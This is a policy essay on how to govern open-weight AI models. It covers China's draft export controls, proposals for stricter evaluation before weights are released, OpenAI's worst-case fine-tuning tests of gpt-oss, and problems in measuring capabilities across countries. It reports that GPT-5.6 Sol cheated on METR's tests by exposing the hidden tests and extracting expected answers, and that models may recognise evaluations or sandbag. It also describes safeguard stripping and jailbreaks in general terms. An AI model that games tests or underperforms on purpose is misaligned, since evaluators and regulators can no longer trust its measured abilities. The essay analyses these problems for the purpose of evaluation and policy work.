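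That dependence became less theoretical on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. The Wire China had reported earlier signs. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release.

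China's draft rules would restrict exports of the core technology, including weights, of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both meet the size threshold. The ministry wants to prevent attackers from misusing the models against critical infrastructure, and American critics of open weights have much the same worry. The draft would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences.

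China's proposed export controls are only a draft, and officials were taking comments until 15 November, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which no earlier revision of the list required, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam also notes that the controls would not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps. A foreign customer might then be able to rent the best Chinese model but not download it, even though many of these customers were trying to stop depending on rented models.

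Sovereignty is therefore a good argument for having open-weight models from several countries, but a weaker one for relying on whichever country currently releases them most freely. American companies have their own interest in that reliance. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which OpenAI published when it released open-weight models, argued that they would let governments keep sensitive data at home. It also called AI models a form of soft power and described countries building on "US-led rails". A government that wants independence might reasonably hesitate to rely on American models too.

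### Exempting models below the frontier

Supporters of open release agree with Lehane that rules for frontier models should exempt less capable open models. The letter's signatories want organisations to use frontier models only for frontier problems and smaller, specialised ones elsewhere. A model that a clinic runs on its own server to sort appointment requests has little to do with biological weapons, and its supplier shouldn't need a safety case to publish an update.

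Hardly anyone disagrees about the clinic, which a capability threshold already protects. An exemption for open weights therefore changes the outcome only for open models that cross the threshold. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave a reason to concentrate on closed models even so. Closed models were ahead, so auditing them could show what open models could later do. That warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before an open model catches up, and in July 2026 UK AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at just four to seven months.

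Supporters of open release divide over the models that do cross the threshold. Brookings published an argument that policies impeding open-weight development would be the greatest single potential threat to American AI leadership. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns against government restricting the industry and favouring one kind of model over another. If that concern is valid, it is a reason to reject special exemptions for open weights as well as special restrictions on them.

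Beijing seems to be moving towards a middle course, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models for security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The European Union also exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers as well, with the openness of each release depending on a rigorous risk assessment. SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has published a plan to start with a monitored API and widen access, up to full release, only as the evidence supports it. These approaches protect open weights below some level of danger, but above that level they come close to the single standard that Amodei wants.

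### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

The closed laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal provision that would let them cooperate on security without risking a collusion case. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes granting it only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

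The laboratories' request addresses a real obstacle. Antitrust law bars competitors from fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model could look like a violation. According to an article in Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let their researchers contact rivals directly about security problems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. An article in Lawfare suggests they may have feared more scrutiny if they had shared unreleased models. The same article lists joint standard-setting and agreements to pause development among the kinds of cooperation at stake.

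The schedule is meant to make American releases predictable. American companies publish weights at their own discretion, so a startup choosing a model cannot know whether it will have a successor. Chinese laboratories release more often and on easier terms. The Institute counted releases above 20 billion parameters and found that 81% of the Chinese ones had permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The Institute expects regular American releases to win back some of those users, because many hosts would compete to offer them cheaply.

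The models would have to outperform Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and pose no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The Institute believes such models exist, though it concedes that the range may be narrow. It may be narrower still for coding, because a model that takes customers from Kimi K3 has to work with software about as well as K3 does, and much of that skill also helps in finding flaws to exploit.

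Tying the safe harbour to publication also complicates incentives. If a laboratory lost the safe harbour because its models kept failing the evaluation, it would lose its legal room to cooperate just when its models were most dangerous. If it kept the safe harbour, a laboratory that would rather not publish would have a reason to fail. Evaluators would also know that a failed test might disrupt a release that thousands of businesses were expecting. Congress could avoid these problems by permitting narrow security cooperation whether or not anyone published weights, and funding open models in some other way.

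### Hedlin's case for safer American models

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a US ban on open-weight models would be a mistake. He accepts that users can often strip an open model's safeguards easily and that nobody can recall the model after release. But he expects that under a ban, Chinese models would keep spreading, while the United States, which has the most safety researchers and about 75% of the world's computing capacity, would have stopped releasing them. He wants the United States to develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and to build safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. It could then share these methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

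He makes three proposals. The federal government would set performance and safety criteria in advance and promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open models met them, paying only on delivery and taking no shares. Agencies that benefit from running and adapting their own models would prefer secure American open models when they buy. Closed laboratories would consider selling distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the outputs of the best models. This last proposal fits the letter's distinction between legitimate distillation and theft, since a licence would show that the distillation was legitimate.

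But a safer American model mainly changes what law-abiding people use. A company choosing between two equally good models may well pick the safer one, but someone planning an attack will pick whichever helps most, and the Chinese model will still be available. Hedlin's plan therefore reduces misuse only if Chinese developers adopt the American methods or the two governments agree on limits. The prize money would also need a demanding test, because a model that refused dangerous requests on the day of delivery could meet a badly written criterion and then lose its safeguards within a week.

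Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on a safety framework for frontier open-weight models if both countries published them, because both would be giving something up. If the United States had none of its own, China could see a proposed framework as a way to cripple its industry. He expects the framework to differ from the rules for closed models.

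## The case for separate, stricter duties before weights are published

Some researchers want separate rules for open weights. A company's single decision to publish weights covers every version that anyone later makes from them, so these researchers think the company should have to prove more before release than one launching a service.

Existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues), published in May 2026 by RAND, an American research organisation. Some open-weight developers agree. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tests designed for open release. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its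 GLM models, and the other five work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise specialising in AI safety.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and could not have rolled back. People download it more than 3 million times a month.

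Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. It doesn't justify asking for more evidence every time, because being unable to recall a model hardly matters if the model is harmless. Waiting also has drawbacks. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.2 for a few months, Hugging Face's security team could not have used it to analyse July's attack.

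Closed models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get past a model's refusals) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers can also remove some safeguards from a closed model if the company lets them fine-tune it (train it further). A company that sells fine-tuning should probably test for this, but it can still fix the model or cut off a customer. The case for stricter duties before weights are published therefore depends less on closed models having reliable safeguards than on their developers being able to repair them.

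Tse and colleagues limit their framework to misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

### What the RAND review counted

Paskov and colleagues propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models (PE1 to PE4). They reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

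Undisclosed tests could change the count, because a company that tested a modified model and told nobody would look to a reviewer like one that had never tested. A company that ran tests would usually want credit for them, though it would have less reason to mention a bad result. For a regulator, secret testing is little better than no testing, since nobody outside the company can rely on it.

Which models the families contained probably matters more. A family of small models for phones doesn't need the same tests as one that rivals the best closed models, but each counts as one of the 37. If many of the families were far from the frontier, the low count would be less alarming than it looks.

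*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document from an international scientific exchange, also describes tests of maliciously modified models as uncommon. It cites Paskov and colleagues and four other papers, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

### Testing the model that an attacker could make

Because an open-weight model has no single deployed system to test, Tse and colleagues want evaluators to measure the most that a capable attacker could get out of the weights. Evaluators would need full access to the model and would have to modify it themselves. Prompting the released version alone would establish a minimum level of capability, but not how much further training could add.

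The framework describes four kinds of user, ranging from ordinary people who don't modify the weights to organisations with as much money and computing power as a developer. Modifying the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, but one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that thousands of such versions are already on Hugging Face. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could get past the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. A test should therefore assume a very capable attacker, even if hardly any users are that capable.

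Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model. A company that had tested a model for its own paid service would have to test it again before publishing the weights. This requirement most clearly distinguishes their approach from a single standard based only on a model's capabilities.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

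OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. The researchers made a version that no longer refused dangerous requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

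The researchers compared the modified versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both fields, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below that level too. In biology, they also compared the modified versions with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Modified gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
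|---|---|---|
| o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not compared |

It was easy to cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. The extra training in hacking made little difference, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks. It failed them mainly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

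OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used these results to assess whether attackers could bring the model up to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish. Because the model passed, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld one that failed.

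The study may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple. But they did not modify the rival open models, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead over them. SecureBio took part in some of the testing, but OpenAI designed the attack, set the threshold and decided whether to publish.

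A result like this also goes out of date. The weights OpenAI published in 2025 will stay the same, but an attacker in 2027 can train them with newer methods.

Wallace and colleagues add that developers should consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models. Otherwise, a series of small advances could eventually bring open models to the High level without any single release looking significant. OpenAI's second question alone would not prevent this.

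### Safety margins, waiting periods and staged release

The simplest rule would forbid developers from publishing a frontier model's weights until evaluators had modified the model and found it below a capability threshold. Tse and colleagues would add a safety margin by treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can control access and catch some misuse.

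This margin could count the same risk twice. If evaluators have already measured the model at its most dangerous, after modification, the margin doesn't need to allow for modification again, but it still needs to allow for better methods of attack and for misuse that the developer can't see. Tse and colleagues set their thresholds through a holistic judgment that includes how well society could withstand the harm. Two regulators with the same test results could easily disagree about that. The British government had asked in its 2023 paper for thresholds specific enough to avoid such disagreements.

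The framework also bases the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind would need only a simplified evaluation. This spares developers of small models, but the standard rises as closed models improve. A model that can break into a hospital's network might therefore need less testing next year, even though it would be just as dangerous to the hospital. A fixed capability threshold avoids this problem.

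A waiting period would delay publication until a set time after the developer finishes a model. Someone who thinks publication is the riskier act would at least want CAISI to have the same 30 days with open models that it has with closed ones. The delay is useful only if people use the time, for example to test modified versions of the model or fix software flaws it can find. It would also delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones, so it makes most sense for models above a threshold.

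In a staged release, each step depends on what people learned from the one before. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks (the danger that people will use a model's helpful abilities to cause harm), Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also proposes staged releases, along with support for defenders and research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

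A delay for testing does not always show caution about releasing weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small in July and planned to release its weights after testing. But the company had already published the weights of the larger Inkling, so the smaller model's abilities are unlikely to have been the main worry.

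Giving vetted partners and API customers access first can reveal a good deal about a model, including how people try to misuse it, but not everything that strangers will do with the weights. Publishing the weights at the end of a staged release is also as irreversible as publishing them immediately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Its developer, Z.ai, may have known about this ability and judged the risk acceptable, or its evaluations may have missed it.

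Even some people who worry about restrictions support staged release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, describes pre-release evaluations and staged deployment as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms.

### Small developers, foreign releases and unlikely attackers

The first objection to these duties is their cost. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its own training systems and specialists, which few companies have. A company that has trained a frontier model from scratch can probably afford such a test, since the training cost far more. A company with forty employees that has adapted someone else's model might not be able to.

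Some of the work is cheaper because *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides free tools for comparing a model with and without its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes, it found that removing the safeguards increased dangerous abilities more in larger models. But removing safeguards is only part of what OpenAI did, and a small company might need a public body to carry out the rest. The company could still offer the model through a monitored service until it had been tested.

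Regulators would also have to decide when a test is worth its cost. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) warns that regulators lack methods for deciding this and may therefore protect the public too little or burden developers too much.

The second objection is that a national rule doesn't bind foreign developers. A government can test foreign models after release. Hansen of MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that in early 2026 CAISI was looking for companies that could quickly host new open-weight models for national security tests. Banks and hospitals could use the results to learn what to prepare for, but the tests come too late to stop publication. Withholding a domestic model may also prevent little harm if an equally capable foreign one is already available. Z.ai's work on the framework suggests that some Chinese developers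 would accept stricter duties, but the framework is only guidance, and Z.ai can decide for itself whether its next model is too dangerous to publish.

Finally, worst-case tests may exaggerate misuse. Few people have the money, skill and desire to carry out the attack that Wallace and colleagues imagined, and most of their biology tests substituted harmless tasks for the difficult steps. In another demonstration, described by Tech Policy Press, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not that its instructions would have worked.

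A worst-case test measures what a capable attacker could do. Regulators would need to estimate separately how likely anyone is to try, and to consider how much damage one attacker could cause. They could reasonably require worst-case tests for help with biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, and accept simpler tests for spam.

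## Can capabilities be measured the same way in every country?

If a law attaches duties to a dangerous ability, testers in London and Seoul need to agree on whether a model has it. They could now get very different scores from the same model even if neither makes a mistake.

Governments have agreed on part of a method for measuring capabilities. In July 2026, institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States completed their first shared guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is written for outside evaluators and covers tests that software can mark, mostly multiple-choice and open-ended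 questions.

The guide does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task, so it leaves out much of what the thresholds depend on. OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns the help a model gives a novice, and a model that breaks into a network is acting as an agent. So far, the ten members have mainly agreed on how to write and score question-and-answer tests. According to AISI, they plan to work on agents next.

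### What two testers would have to agree on

Suppose institutes in Ottawa and Singapore both want to know how well a new model answers graduate-level chemistry questions. They first need to check that they are testing the same model. Two copies with the same product name may differ, because the developer may update the model and a company that hosts it may run a compressed version. The Network warns that different hosts can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. The institutes also have to agree on whether to test with safeguards switched on, since a refusal can look like a wrong answer. If the model is open-weight, they can at least check that they have identical files, but if it is closed, they usually have to rely on the developer to tell them whether they are testing the same version.

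They also need the same questions, chosen for a stated purpose. The Network asks evaluators to define the ability they are measuring and explain why the tasks measure it. A model that passes a chemistry exam may still be little help to someone trying to fix a failing experiment.

Test results also depend on the harness, which includes the tools the model can use. If testers in Ottawa give the model a calculator and web search while testers in Singapore give it neither, they are testing two different systems, and the one in Ottawa may find the answers online.

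Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. The Network suggests splitting the questions into a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator who tunes on the final questions will get a score that is too high. But splitting a small test leaves few questions for the final score. If Canada's institute starts with 100 questions and keeps 25 for the end, a model that gets 60% of them right has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. If Singapore's institute keeps a different 25, the two scores could differ by 20 points through chance alone. The Network therefore treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

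A test's compute budget sets how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A Canadian evaluator that allows one attempt could report 30%, a Singaporean evaluator that allows ten could report 97%, and both would be right. Which figure is more useful depends on the risk being assessed. Someone probing a company's network can often make many attempts, while someone handling a pathogen may not get many.

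The Network says the scoring rule should always be the same, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. This is a sensible compromise, because testing a model with a prompt that confuses it shows little about what it could do with a better prompt. Another language model often does the scoring, so evaluators should check a sample of its scores against human scores.

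A human baseline shows whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive. Repeated trials are needed to show how much the score varies. Scores vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next token. Even then, the way a host groups requests can alone change an answer.

Finally, evaluators need to disclose what they did. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its playbook for third-party evaluations, under which evaluators should report the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the available resources and the checks on the results. The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs and record the version of the test code. AISI reports that Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible but would withhold dangerous biological or hacking questions and details of successful jailbreaks.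 Withholding these is hard to avoid, but countries that don't trust each other may then be unable to repeat each other's most important tests.

Some tests can differ between countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that tests of a deployed system should reflect its particular use and audience. A Kenyan health service and a Korean bank can reasonably test the same chatbot for different things. The case for uniform tests is strongest for the few capabilities that would trigger legal duties.

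### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with how many people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. The table gives each run's score, with its cost rounded to the nearest $100.

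| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

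OpenAI had found the probable reason in July, when it looked into the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

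A standard would have to name the set of games, the harness and the reasoning effort to get one number. The Standard harness gives 62.7% at "max" effort, while the Provider Adapter gives 98.6% at "max" and 99.9% at "high". Testers should choose the setting in advance, because picking the best of six results afterwards is a form of tuning on the test questions. A budget would also matter, since with a limit of $20,000 a run, four of the six Provider Adapter runs could have finished, but none of the Standard ones.

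The choice of harness depends on what the score is for. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to test a model with the features its maker designed for it, and will publish both scores. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about the Provider Adapter score, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker harness. If a law set a threshold at 80%, Astra would be below it under one harness and well above it under the other.

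But the strongest known harness changes over time. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says its own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, a model that tested safely below the threshold could cross it without any change to its weights. This matters especially for open-weight models, because people can combine them with new harnesses long after the developer has finished testing.

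Failing to name the harness also produces bad comparisons. Many people repeated the claim that Astra had scored 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW had made the same comparison itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

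Even the human baseline depends on what is measured. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of the games. OpenAI estimates from the public game logs that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be right, because ARC Prize's claim is about whether people can solve the games, while the score reflects how efficiently an ordinary person plays them. A standard that imposed new duties at "human level" would have to specify which measure applies.

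### Scoring a model that cheats

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of many lengths and finding the length at which its success rate falls to half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the time horizon with how long the model can keep running.

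METR (2026) had trouble testing GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

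| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a single time horizon of 11.3 hours. To get the same result, another institute would also need METR's definition of cheating and its method of detection. If it applied the same rule but missed half the cheating, it would count those attempts as successes and report a longer time horizon. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often models cheat, so a standard would have to specify those too.

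Even with all of that in place, two institutes could agree on 11.3 hours and both be wrong. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but it can make a model that cheats more look less capable. Sol may have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

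Discarding the attempts doesn't solve this, because it leaves METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Repairing and rerunning the tasks would probably be better, but it takes time, and the next model may find new faults. Meanwhile, a standard could let evaluators report a test as inconclusive.

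In effect METR did this, and turned to other evidence. It judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the general trend in AI and on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. That judgment is reasonable, but another country would find it much harder to reproduce than a score.

METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version METR calls "railfree", presumably one without its usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information. A disclosure standard could let developers remove trade secrets but not unwelcome findings.

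### Recognised tests, leaked questions and saturated benchmarks

METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation itself. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Evaluators can search its written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but the Network cautions that finding none doesn't prove it hasn't. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises testers to check whether a low score reflects sandbagging or a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

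Open weights make capabilities easier to measure, because evaluators can train away a model's refusals and vary its settings without the developer's permission. RAND's researchers want this kind of testing done before a model is released.

Evaluators can also keep their test questions secret more easily with open weights. If a model's training data included the questions, its score will probably be too high, so evaluators keep some of them private. But when they test a closed model through its ordinary service, they send those questions to the developer. An institute that has the weights can run the test on its own computers.

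Secret questions are hard to use in an international standard, however, because a set shared by ten institutes could leak from any of them, and if each institute writes its own, their scores may not be comparable. The institutes could use a shared public set to check that their methods agree, and private national sets to detect models that had been trained on the public one. If a model scored much higher on the public set, that would be a reason to investigate, though the private questions might just be harder.

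Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that the best models score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish them. This can happen quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July under the Standard harness, and Astra scored nearly 100% in September under the Provider Adapter. International standards change much more slowly, so writing a particular benchmark into one would be unwise. A standard could instead set out how to choose a replacement for a saturated benchmark and require evaluators to run the old and new tests on some of the same models, so that they could compare the results.

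### Perplexity

In OpenAI's 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry use a measure he thinks will stay informative as new benchmarks replace old ones.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure its perplexity, an evaluator takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

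perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

The part inside the outer brackets, including the minus sign, is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. OpenAI reports this figure.

Suppose the text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms add up to about −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 1.99. Perfect prediction would give a log-perplexity of zero and a perplexity of 1.

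OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On this sample, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that a later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

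He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check a model's written reasoning for problems. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this company policy. OpenAI now considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. It thinks the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model.

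Neither text says where the first limit should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki's proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman has described limits on superintelligence as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

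Perplexity is attractive mainly because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before the model can do much on an ordinary benchmark, so it could serve as a warning to prepare tests and safeguards. It also doesn't depend on testers guessing which abilities to look for. But the limit is hard to set because perplexity isn't tied to particular abilities, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical ability could have improved together without the first causing the second, since almost everything about these models has been improving.

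### What perplexity misses

Pachocki is fairly open about the weaknesses of his proposal. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't account for progress outside pretraining. A model can solve much harder problems when it reasons step by step before answering, but this doesn't lower its perplexity.

According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress between them seems to have come from further training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would therefore probably have allowed GPT-5.2 as well. This is a strong argument against ever using perplexity alone, which OpenAI doesn't propose to do.

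Comparing laboratories is also difficult because each uses different test data and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 20 for each. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the first model's log-perplexity, which is the average per token, is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0. The first model looks better only because its tokenizer produced more tokens.

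Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, thezvi reports. This divides by the length of the passage rather than the number of tokens, so both models would get about 0.29. Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with OpenAI's, because the two companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls the access to OpenAI's data a special case.

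A model's score in bits per byte still depends on which text is used. A model trained mostly on code will do better on OpenAI's sample than one trained mostly on medical papers, regardless of which is more dangerous in a biology laboratory. A shared standard would need several kinds of text, probably in several languages, and someone would have to decide how much each should count.

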